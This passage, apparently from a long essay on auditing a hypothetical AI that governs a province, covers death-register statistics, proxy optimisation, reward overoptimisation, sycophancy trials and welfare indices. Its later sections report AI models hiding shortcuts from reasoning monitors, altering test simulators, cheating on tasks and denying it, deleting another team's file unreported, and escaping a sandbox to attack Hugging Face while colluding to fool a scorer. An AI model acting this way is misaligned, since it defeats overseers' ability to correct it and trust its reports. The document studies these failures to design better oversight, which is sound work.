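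These figures assume that the auditors know the expected number exactly. But flu and hot summers affect many people at once, so a larger population does not average out their effects. If such events change the expected number by about 3% in a typical year, auditors would need about 36 years instead of one to detect a 1% excess in a population with 80,000 deaths a year. Comparison with a neighbouring province that had the same flu and weather would remove much of this variation.

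Auditors could also miss a large error if it grew slowly. In the invented province, annual deaths rise by about 14 each year at first and later by about 21. The difference between two years' totals varies by about 40 through chance alone, so an auditor who compared each year only with the one before might never notice the rise. Auditors need to compare each year with a fixed year, or with something else outside the steward's control.

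### When the steward also improves medicine

A fixed year is a poor baseline if the steward is good at medicine. Suppose that, without a value error, its research would reduce deaths among the over-eighties by 2% a year, from 800 in year zero to about 654 in year ten. If its cuts to home care add 10%, the register will show 719 deaths in year ten. That is 81 fewer than when the steward took over, and people will probably be grateful, but it is 65 more than there would have been that year without the error.

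The excess of 65 deaths is more than large enough to distinguish from chance, but the auditors can't detect it without knowing the figure of 654, which they can't get from the register because it lists only deaths that happened. Case and Deaton's count of avoidable deaths among middle-aged Americans similarly depended on whether they compared the actual death rate with one that stayed level or one that kept falling.

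Waiting longer does not solve this, because more years of data make the estimate of the actual death rate more precise but do not make the baseline more accurate. If the auditors use the average of the five years before the steward took over, and nobody disputes that choice, chance still makes the baseline uncertain by about 1.6%, which is more than a 1% excess.

It would be better to make the steward introduce each policy in randomly chosen districts first. Suppose half the districts, with 400 expected deaths a year, get the new home-care rules and the other half keep the old ones. A policy that adds 10% to deaths would cause about 40 more a year in the first half, and the difference would reach two standard deviations after about two years. Medical progress and flu would affect both halves alike. But the comparison would reveal only errors that differ between districts. If the steward undervalued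 old people so much that it never looked for a treatment for frailty, both halves would do equally badly. Finding such an error would require comparison with a place the steward doesn't govern, or an independent estimate of what medicine could have achieved.

### What optimising a partial list does

In the models so far, the steward pursues its own aims while the auditors watch the register. Developers might instead train it to improve the measures on a list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when such a list is incomplete.

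In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but resources limit how much of everything is possible at once, and each attribute has a lowest level. An AI system receives a score that depends on only some of the attributes. It changes the world step by step, and the score either reaches its maximum or grows without limit. If the world converges to a fixed state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest level, because otherwise the system could reduce that attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise the score.

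This would do little harm if the missing attributes hardly mattered. Their main theorem adds a condition, which is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each extra unit of an attribute then does less good while losses in other attributes do more harm. Provided that a missing attribute can fall low enough, complete optimisation of every incomplete score brings welfare below any given level if and only if the condition holds.

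An example with three goods shows the size of the effect. Suppose health, housing and companionship share a budget of 9, and welfare is the sum of their logarithms, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Welfare is highest when each good gets 3. Now suppose the list includes only health and housing, and companionship can't fall below 0.1.

| Companionship | Health and housing, each | Indicator (health and housing only) | Welfare (all three goods) |
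|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.51 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | 4.45 | 2.99 | 0.68 |

The indicator improves in every row while welfare falls, and most of the welfare loss comes when companionship is already low. Reducing companionship from 3 to 2 raises the indicator by 0.31 and lowers welfare by 0.10, but reducing it from 1 to 0.1 raises the indicator by only 0.21 and lowers welfare by 2.09.

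Optimising a partial list can also raise welfare at first. If the province begins with 2 units each of health and housing and 5 of companionship, welfare starts at 3.00, rises to 3.30 as resources move to the listed goods, and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the system optimises, its users and designers end up worse off than they began.

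Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem shows only that optimising a partial list would make things worse if the omitted goods could fall far enough, not that it will. In the example, if companionship can fall no lower than 1, welfare ends at 2.77, but if it can fall to 0.01, welfare ends at −1.60. Neth also points out that the theorem's condition rules out any measure of welfare with a worst possible value, although optimisation could do harm even if there were a limit to how bad life could get.

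Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some unlisted good is above its lowest level today and every possible world with that good at its lowest level is worse than today's. Fully optimising the list must then leave people worse off than at the start. Friendship and political freedom plausibly meet this condition, since hardly anyone would give up all of either for slightly better housing. But Neth's result, like the original one, concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

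Neth's argument also gives a reason to protect unlisted goods with guaranteed minimums. If law or custom kept companionship at 1.5 or more, a province that began with 2, 2 and 5 would end with a welfare of 3.05, slightly above its starting 3.00 but well below the 3.30 it could have had. Neth calls a shortfall from the starting point actual proxy loss and a shortfall from the best possible outcome ideal proxy loss. An auditor who compared the province only with year zero would find no loss, as with the falling death rate.

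Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the system to change anything that isn't on the list. Any rise in the score is then a real gain, but someone has to protect the many goods that aren't listed. The other is to keep revising the list so that it always contains the goods that matter most at the margin. With 4 units each of health and housing and 1 of companionship, an extra unit of companionship is worth about four times as much as one of health, so people should add companionship to the list. Revising the list works only if the system moves slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their revisions.

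Revising the list also requires residents to notice what they are losing. In the model, their preferences are fixed, but a steward could change them. If the steward had taught residents to care a tenth as much about companionship, they would rate it below health and leave it off the list.

A newer method of repair has the same weakness. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a faulty human-written score, such as average traffic speed, which can lead self-driving cars to block motorway slip roads. People compare the resulting behaviour with that of an older, safer system, and a learned correction lowers the score of whatever they dislike. On standard test problems, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a score from scratch. But the judges in these experiments were simulated, and their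 answers came from the true objective with some random error. Residents who thought four visits a week were plenty might see nothing to correct.

### How a nearly correct list can fail

A measure under pressure can also go wrong in ways other than leaving something out. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant describe four variants of Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In the regressional variant, a good score is partly due to chance. The district with the fewest deaths last year was partly lucky, and the steward can't reproduce that luck by copying the district. The extremal variant appears far outside normal conditions, where an old pattern may break down. Low death rates usually go with good health, but a province with the lowest possible rate might keep hundreds of unconscious people on life support. In the causal variant, someone changes a measure that goes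 along with a good result but doesn't produce it. Old people who go dancing may live longer because the frail stay at home, in which case taking the frail to dances won't make them live longer. In the adversarial variant, someone with other goals exploits the measure, as the surgeons did when they turned away very ill patients.

Auditors have to allow for the regressional variant of Goodhart's law even if the steward never responds to them. The district with the most deaths among fifty districts has probably been unlucky as well as badly run, and its figures would tend to improve the next year without any help.

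Stuart Armstrong's 2014 essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers a more extreme case, in which people choose among possible futures by inspecting them. Some futures look good because they are good. A few, the siren worlds, look even better because everything in them serves to pass the inspection, and they hide something terrible. The harder people search for the most attractive future, the more likely they are to pick a siren world.

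Suppose one policy plan in a hundred is good and passes the auditors' tests, one in a million is harmful but passes with a higher score because its harm is hidden from the tests, and the rest fail. If the steward tries plans at random and adopts the first that passes, the chance that it adopts a harmful one is about one in 10,000. If it examines ten million plans with the same tests and adopts the one with the highest score, it will almost certainly adopt a harmful one, because about ten of those plans will have hidden harm.

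*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that an AI whose values closely agree with human values can still bring about a disastrous outcome. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. It values three of the settings exactly as people do, but ranks the fourth, which makes two trains collide, above the other three. A sufficiently powerful optimiser with these values will choose the collision. The paper extends the result to a continuous world in which the AI's values differ noticeably from people's in only a tiny share of states. However small that share, some set of values that meets this condition still leads to the worst possible state.

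The proof adds a narrow spike of value at the worst state. Cross and colleagues admit that this is an unnatural set of values and that they have not shown training is likely to produce it. Ordinary training errors may well be less perverse.

Their result about complete lists is closer to the steward's situation. Suppose the list contains everything people care about, and the AI wants more of all of it but weighs the goods differently from how people do. Cross and colleagues prove that for every outcome in which one good can't increase without another decreasing, some way of weighing the goods makes the AI prefer that outcome or come as close to it as possible. In one of their examples, an AI that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals and the satisfaction of the customers, yet ends up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate the food.

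The harm depends on how wrong the weights are. If the steward in the three-goods example gives companionship half its proper weight, companionship falls to 1.8, but welfare falls only from 3.30 to 3.15. If it gives companionship a tenth of its proper weight, welfare falls to 2.06. Slightly wrong weights on a complete list may therefore be tolerable, at least when each good has diminishing returns.

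In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective would have to contain to be safe. They assume a very capable AI and an objective that judges only outcomes. Their minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the AI would need to be given in case most proved unattainable. In their example of an AI that maintains software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the AI might need millions or billions of such descriptions. By comparison, a list of twenty welfare indicators, with weights to three digits, contains perhaps a few hundred bits.

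By that standard, no short list would be a safe target for a very powerful steward. But the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome is no guide to the value of any other. Human welfare is far from this, since a plan that leaves people starving is bad in nearly all its variations. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes have the same value, and argue that the minimum can remain enormous. That version still treats different groups of outcomes as unrelated.

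But they also prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can improve on the starting point if the AI optimises it only gently. Their method penalises the AI for moving far from the policy it began with. The result fits the three-goods example, where the early steps from 2, 2 and 5 help people and the later ones hurt them. Cross and colleagues similarly favour quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the very best. In the example of hidden harm, a steward that picked at random from the top 1% of its plans would again have about a one in 10,000 chance of picking a harmful one.

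### Inspecting an indicator and rewarding it

A target has to rank every outcome the steward could bring about, including ones nobody has imagined, whereas an auditor needs only to recognise some of the bad ones. The results about optimised lists therefore count much more against using indicators as a target than against using them for an audit. If nobody trains the steward on the death register, it has no reason to search for plans that make the register look good, and a high death count remains informative.

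Using the indicators for audits does not make up for gaps in the list, however. In the three-goods example, an auditor who checked only health and housing would see both improve while companionship disappeared. The checks would not cause that loss, but they would not reveal it either. An audit is most useful when it covers goods that the steward's reward leaves out.

Repeated audits can also gradually become a target that stewards are selected or trained to meet. Suppose that out of 100 candidate stewards, 15 are sound, 80 have value errors that an audit would catch, and 5 have errors it would miss. If people try candidates at random and keep the first that passes, the chance of getting a sound one rises from 15% to 75%, but the chance of getting one with an error the audit would miss also rises, from 5% to 25%. Retraining a steward every time it failed could be worse, because each round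 would favour any change that satisfied the auditors, whether or not it corrected the error.

A steward that knew the limit might also stay just inside it, as Shipman could have done. With 800 expected deaths a year and an alarm at 857, it could allow about 30 extra deaths a year and set off the alarm in only about one year in six. Auditors could add up the deaths over several years. After nine years there would be about 270 extra deaths, more than three standard deviations above the expected total.

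Marklund and colleagues describe an AI that manages an electricity grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It also changes the simulator that tests its software so that the software keeps passing. The grid appears more reliable while the risk of a huge blackout grows. If engineers had kept their own simulator and left its results out of the AI's score, the AI would have been unable to change it and would have had no reason to. A death register that the steward can't edit, and that nobody uses to train it, would be a similar safeguard.

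### Limiting influence on preferences directly

Death records can reveal hidden harm after it has occurred. Kanwal and Tran propose acting earlier, by limiting how far an AI system may change people's preferences. They compare what people want under the system with what people would have wanted under a baseline policy. They set a maximum for the difference at any one time and a budget, B, for the sum of the differences over the whole period.

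In the invented province, the number of visits people expect falls from ten to four over ten years, or 0.6 a year if the decline is steady. Suppose people would still have expected ten visits without the steward. A maximum difference of 2 would stop the steward in year four, when the difference reaches 2.4. A budget of 10 would stop it in year six. If the death rate had also risen steadily, the register would show about 57 extra deaths by year four, barely two standard deviations. The limit on influence would therefore work about as quickly as the death register, and it could also catch changes that never affect anyone's health.

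The measurement would be difficult because somebody has to infer preferences from what people say and do, and nobody can observe what people would have wanted without the steward. Kanwal and Tran leave both the baseline and the size of the limits open. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, so for an AI tutor it might be the influence of a human teacher. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is a bad guide when people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. A campaign that taught the women near Mahabubnagar to demand clean water would use up the budget just as a campaign to lower their expectations would.

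The formula has gaps too. It compares average preferences, so a steward could persuade half the province to expect fourteen visits and the other half to expect six without using any of its budget. The maximum also doesn't limit how fast preferences change, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to. As written, it limits only how far preferences may be from the baseline at any moment, so a steward could move them to that limit in a week.

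A steward that cut home care without changing anyone's expectations would stay within any budget of this kind, but the families would then complain.

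## Experiments and usage data from present AI systems

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots, which developers train partly on what users approve of. Although no AI governs a society, researchers can use these chatbots to check whether people give good ratings to an AI that may be making them worse off, and whether a measure stays reliable once developers train an AI on it.

### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

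*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between people and Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for signs of disempowerment, defined as holding false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that don't fit one's own values, or acting against those values. Because a transcript rarely shows what somebody really values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, if a chatbot assures a user that colleagues are spying on them, that counts as potential disempowerment whether or not the user is convinced, because it could distort the user's beliefs.

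To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

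Only about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was even rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some users' beliefs or actions had actually been distorted. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had written and regretting it at once. These figures are probably too low, because people who never notice a mistake don't mention it to the chatbot.

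To find out how users rated such conversations, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
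| Signs that the user had acted against their own values or made a value judgement that wasn't their own | Much lower |

The last two rows differ because of what the users knew. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to complain, like the families in the invented province who had never heard what eight visits a week used to do. Users who had sent a message they regretted knew that something had gone wrong. But the low ratings in the last row are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign to find these cases.

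The study doesn't prove that misleading people raises ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who already like Claude may also confide in it more and rate it more generously. But the pattern was similar across subjects, so it didn't arise just because people rate romantic advice more highly than help with code.

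A small difference in user ratings could have a large effect if developers trained on it repeatedly. Suppose 5% of conversations could mislead people, and users approve of 85% of these but only 75% of the others. If a developer trains each new version only on the approved conversations, and each version copies their mix exactly, the share of potentially misleading conversations rises from 5% to 5.6% after one round and to about 16% after ten.

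Real training seems to be more complicated than this. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses to score Claude's answers, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more answers didn't much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The preference model therefore didn't favour disempowering answers, as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings tended to, but it didn't correct the behaviour either.

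Choosing among 32 answers is also fairly weak optimization pressure, and the test scored one reply at a time. Carroll and colleagues proved that an AI can gain by changing people's preferences, but their proof applies to systems that plan over many steps, so this test could not have detected that incentive.

The disempowerment ratings are only partly like an objective indicator. Nobody asked the users for their opinion, but an AI model had to judge what they wrote, which takes far more interpretation than counting deaths. The model came from the same company as the chatbot, so using this method on a steward could mean having a related AI model evaluate it.

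The definition has a deeper problem, because it compares people's judgements and actions with their own values. If a steward changed those values over several decades, people who acted on the new ones might not count as disempowered.

### Trials of flattering and friendly chatbots

Usage data can't show what caused the higher ratings, so experiments that control how the AI behaves are a useful addition. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people who discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic model, which flattered them and took their side, became less willing to repair the conflict than those who talked to a model that didn't flatter them. Yet they rated the sycophantic model's answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. The flattering answers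 mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the results.

Some of these participants may have been right not to apologise, so being less willing to make peace doesn't always mean being worse off. But the other person in the quarrel doesn't rate the chatbot, so approval ratings would miss the harm to that person even if every user judged their own interests perfectly. A steward's decisions about old people's care would likewise affect many people too ill to answer a survey.

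Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether "liking" an AI, meaning enjoying it, can diverge from "wanting" it, meaning feeling driven to go back to it, as happens in some addictions. They adjusted the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal at −1 to very eager for a relationship at +1. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and had them talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A comparison group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

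At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. They never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful. But these versions made people more attached. Participants were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, while the feeling of being understood declined. People also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After four weeks, the conversations had produced no discernible benefit to people's emotional and social well-being.

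The trial shows that an AI can make people want it more without doing them any measurable good. This is weaker than showing that people approve of an AI while it makes them worse off. Participants' liking for the AI fell, so asking them again later partly corrected the misleading early ratings. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. In the province, asking again would have made matters worse, because expectations fell faster than care did.

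Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the best liked and the most likely to cause attachment. A developer who tuned a chatbot only for good ratings could therefore unintentionally end up near the level that makes people most attached. Some products may already be moving in that direction. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, with the median 2025 model at about 0.28 on their scale.

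The three studies used quite different signs of harm.

| Study | Signs of approval | Signs of harm or lack of benefit | Source of the second kind of sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs up or down | Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions | An AI model's reading of transcripts |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ratings of quality, trust and likelihood of returning | Less willingness to repair a conflict | Participants' own answers |
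| Kirk and colleagues | Ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was | Attachment without better psychosocial health | Participants' own answers |

The two trials relied on people's own answers to measure both their approval of the AI and the downsides that came with it. Such answers can still be useful, because a person may rate an AI highly and yet report, in answer to a different question, that they are no less lonely. But if an AI changed the standards by which people judge their own well-being, as the steward's leaflets did, well-being questionnaires could miss the damage too. Sharma and colleagues also cite a trial by Lennart Luettgau and others in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice without becoming any better off, but that result also concerned well-being rather than physical health.

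None of these three studies measured deaths, and a trial the size of Kirk and colleagues' would have been too small to learn much from them. If 1% of adults die each year, only one or two of its 2,028 regular users would die in four weeks. To detect a 10% rise in deaths at two standard deviations, researchers would need to follow about 80,000 people in each of two groups for a year. A steward that governed millions of people could run a trial that large. In studies of chatbots, sleep, prescriptions or visits to the doctor would probably change sooner than death rates, and researchers could collect records of them without asking people how satisfied they were.

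### What happens to a score during training

In the trials, researchers changed an AI and then studied how people responded. They can instead train an AI on one score and evaluate it on another to test whether the first score is still reliable after optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this without human judges. They used a fixed "gold" model as the source of correct scores and trained a second model to imitate it. They then optimised a language model to score well on the imitation and checked the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. The imitation was accurate enough to guide small improvements, but with further optimisation the language model found answers that the imitation overrated. Gao and colleagues note that the curves look very similar to those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's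 model of partial objectives.

The gold score followed the formula R = d(α − β log d), where d measures how far training has moved the language model from where it started. The constants α and β depend on the size of the imitation model and on how much data it learned from. The table shows an example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, using natural logarithms.

| Distance from the starting model, d | Gain in the gold score, R |
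|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The gain is greatest at a distance of about 2.7 and falls to zero at about 7.4. For any positive α and β, the formula implies that training about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point erases the whole gain. The developer couldn't find that stopping point by watching the imitation's score.

Some newer training methods adjust the language model directly to people's choices, with no separate model to predict them. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the same formula fits them well. Judges often prefer longer answers, so the researchers also tried correcting for length, but this didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Fixing one known fault in a welfare indicator might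 likewise fail to stop over-optimisation if the steward were still training on that indicator.

More human feedback might postpone the decline, but it is hard to say by how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear rule for its effect. Developers of a steward would therefore struggle to predict how far they could safely train it on a given set of citizens' judgements.

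The gold score could reveal the decline because nobody had trained on it, which supports using a death register only for audits. But the experimenters defined the gold score as the truth, whereas a death register covers only part of what matters.

### When a penalty reached a model's written reasoning

A recent case at Google shows how an audit measure can become a target by accident. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs that a model is taking shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without doing what it should. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning itself.

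According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, it also rose by 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
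|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 112 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |

An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter. One who read the reasoning more carefully would still have missed about four times as many shortcuts as before. The problem was visible in the solutions, which record what the model did rather than what it wrote about it.

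This was a single small run, and its model was never used in a product. But Google found that in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the words associated with shortcuts stayed about as frequent throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

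A steward might write memos explaining why it set home care at four visits a week. If its developers penalised every memo that put money before old people's comfort, the steward might stop writing such memos but keep the same policy. The Google result is less worrying for a death register, because a model produces its own reasoning and can change it far more easily than it can change records that someone else keeps.

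### How often AI agents cheat

Developers give AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, a score for finishing a job, but an agent can sometimes get the score without doing the job properly. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published test results on how often this happens. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

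| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact order is uncertain, since the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty of that size can't explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Google's models also differ greatly from each other, so training AI systems on scores doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

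This is some of the best evidence that a steward might leave its indicators alone even when it could exploit them, but it comes from short tasks that the testers designed. If a steward made a million decisions a year and one in a hundred offered a chance to cheat, it would cheat 80 times a year at a rate of 0.8% and 6,280 times at a rate of 62.8%. The real number would depend on how tempting those chances were and whether the steward cheated more when it had months to plan.

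The test could also become a target, because developers can see their scores and have a commercial reason to improve them. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, but a lower cheating rate in next year's results might still mean either that agents cheat less or that they cheat in ways the test doesn't detect. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it is less independent than an ideal auditor would be.

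Asking the agents about their behaviour is a poor alternative. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Training an AI on a measure it can exploit may worsen its other behavior as well as make the measure unreliable. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If this happened to a steward, rewarding it for low death counts could make the counts unreliable and also teach it to deceive its overseers about other things.

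Agents have also attacked systems outside the test they were taking. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. A separate office would not be enough to protect a death register from a steward with such abilities. The registrar would also need paper copies or computers that the steward couldn't break into.

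## How lists of welfare indicators are chosen and weighted

Even with a death register that the steward can't alter, auditors have to decide what else to record and how to weigh a fall in one measure against a rise in another. Philosophers, economists and UN committees have faced similar decisions for decades, though not with an AI steward in mind, and their lists differ a good deal.

### Who made the lists

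Nussbaum's list has ten capabilities: a life of normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity (including safety from assault), use of the senses, imagination and thought, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation with other people, relations with other species, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. She drew it up herself, partly from Aristotle's ideas about what makes a life truly human, and revised it in response to criticism. After discussions in India, for example, she put more emphasis on bodily integrity and the right to own property. She wants governments to bring everyone up to a minimum level of all ten, and denies that plenty of one can make up for too little of another.

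Sen has refused to settle on a list of capabilities. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he accepts lists made for a particular purpose but objects to theorists choosing one permanent list for every purpose without public discussion. Auditors of a governing AI could accept this position, since they have a single purpose and could hold the discussion before the AI starts governing.

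Sen also helped with one of the best-known indices, the Human Development Index (HDI), which the economist Mahbub ul Haq and his team at the UN Development Programme (UNDP) introduced in 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Haq wanted a single number simple enough to compete with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. Sen thought any such number too crude, but Haq persuaded him.

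The Multidimensional Poverty Index counts people who lack several basic things. Sabina Alkire and Maria Emma Santos designed it at Oxford, and UNDP began publishing it in 2010. It covers nutrition, child deaths, two measures of schooling and six of living standards, such as electricity and drinking water. Health, schooling and living standards each carry a third of the weight, and people count as poor if their household's deprivations add up to at least a third of the total weight. Alkire and Santos could include only what household surveys already covered in many countries. Interviewers in these surveys ask about facts, not opinions, and weigh and measure people to check their nutrition.

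The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched its well-being framework in 2011. The framework covers eleven areas, from housing to civic engagement, and has more than eighty indicators. The OECD didn't fix any weights, but visitors to its website can set their own and see how the ranking of countries changes.

The newest list is in *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. The UN Secretary-General appointed the group after governments asked for measures to complement GDP. Its fourteen members, most of them economists or statisticians, chose 31 indicators, nearly half of them from the UN's existing development goals. They preferred indicators with agreed methods and regular data, and many of the people they consulted warned them against politically sensitive ones. These criteria tend to favour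 what governments already count. The group accepts that numbers can't meaningfully measure some abuses, such as torture, and wants other kinds of monitoring alongside the list.

| List | Who chose the items | Main basis for choosing | Items that ask for feelings or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nussbaum's ten capabilities | Nussbaum | Philosophical argument and discussion | No indicators attached |
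| Human Development Index | Haq's team at UNDP | Simplicity | None of 4 |
| Multidimensional Poverty Index | Alkire and Santos, with UNDP | What household surveys covered | None of 10 |
| OECD framework | OECD statisticians and member countries | Earlier research on quality of life | All of one area and parts of others |
| UN list | Fourteen appointed experts | Relevance to policy, agreed methods, available data | 7 of 31 |

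The seven opinion items on the UN list concern discrimination, safety after dark, life satisfaction, loneliness, satisfaction with public services, trust in other people and confidence in the civil service. In the invented province, satisfaction with public services would have risen every year while care got worse. Other items use people's reports of facts, such as hours spent on housework or whether a partner has hit them. Lower expectations affect these answers less, though someone who considers a slap normal may not report it as violence.

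### How much income makes up for a lost year of life

The HDI shows how much can depend on the formula that combines the items. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain that the index converts each item to a score between 0 and 1, using a fixed minimum and maximum. These are 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, L, and $100 and $75,000 for yearly income per person, y, adjusted for differences in prices. The index uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar does less for people who already have a lot.

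- Health: H = (L − 20) / 65
- Income: I = ln(y / 100) / ln(750)
- Education: E = the average of two scores, children's expected years of schooling divided by 18 and adults' average years of schooling divided by 15
- HDI = (H × E × I)^(1/3)

In 2023 Benin scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gives an HDI of 0.515.

Because the Human Development Index (HDI) multiplies its scores for health, education and income, higher income can offset shorter lives. If life expectancy falls by one year from L and education stays the same, the HDI stays level when income per person rises from y by y × [(y/100)^(1/(L − 21)) − 1].

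| Life expectancy before the loss | Income per person | Extra income that offsets one lost year | As a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | $40,000 | $4,275 | 10.7% |
| 60.8 years (Benin) | $3,806 | $364 | 9.6% |
| 60 years | $1,000 | $61 | 6.1% |

The maximums cancel out, so these amounts depend only on the two minimums. UNDP chose 20 years because no country had a lower life expectancy in the twentieth century, and $100 because very poor economies produce a lot that official statistics miss. Neither reason concerns how much a year of life is worth. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994) used 25 years and $200. With those minimums in today's formula, $48 rather than $61 would offset the lost year in the last row.

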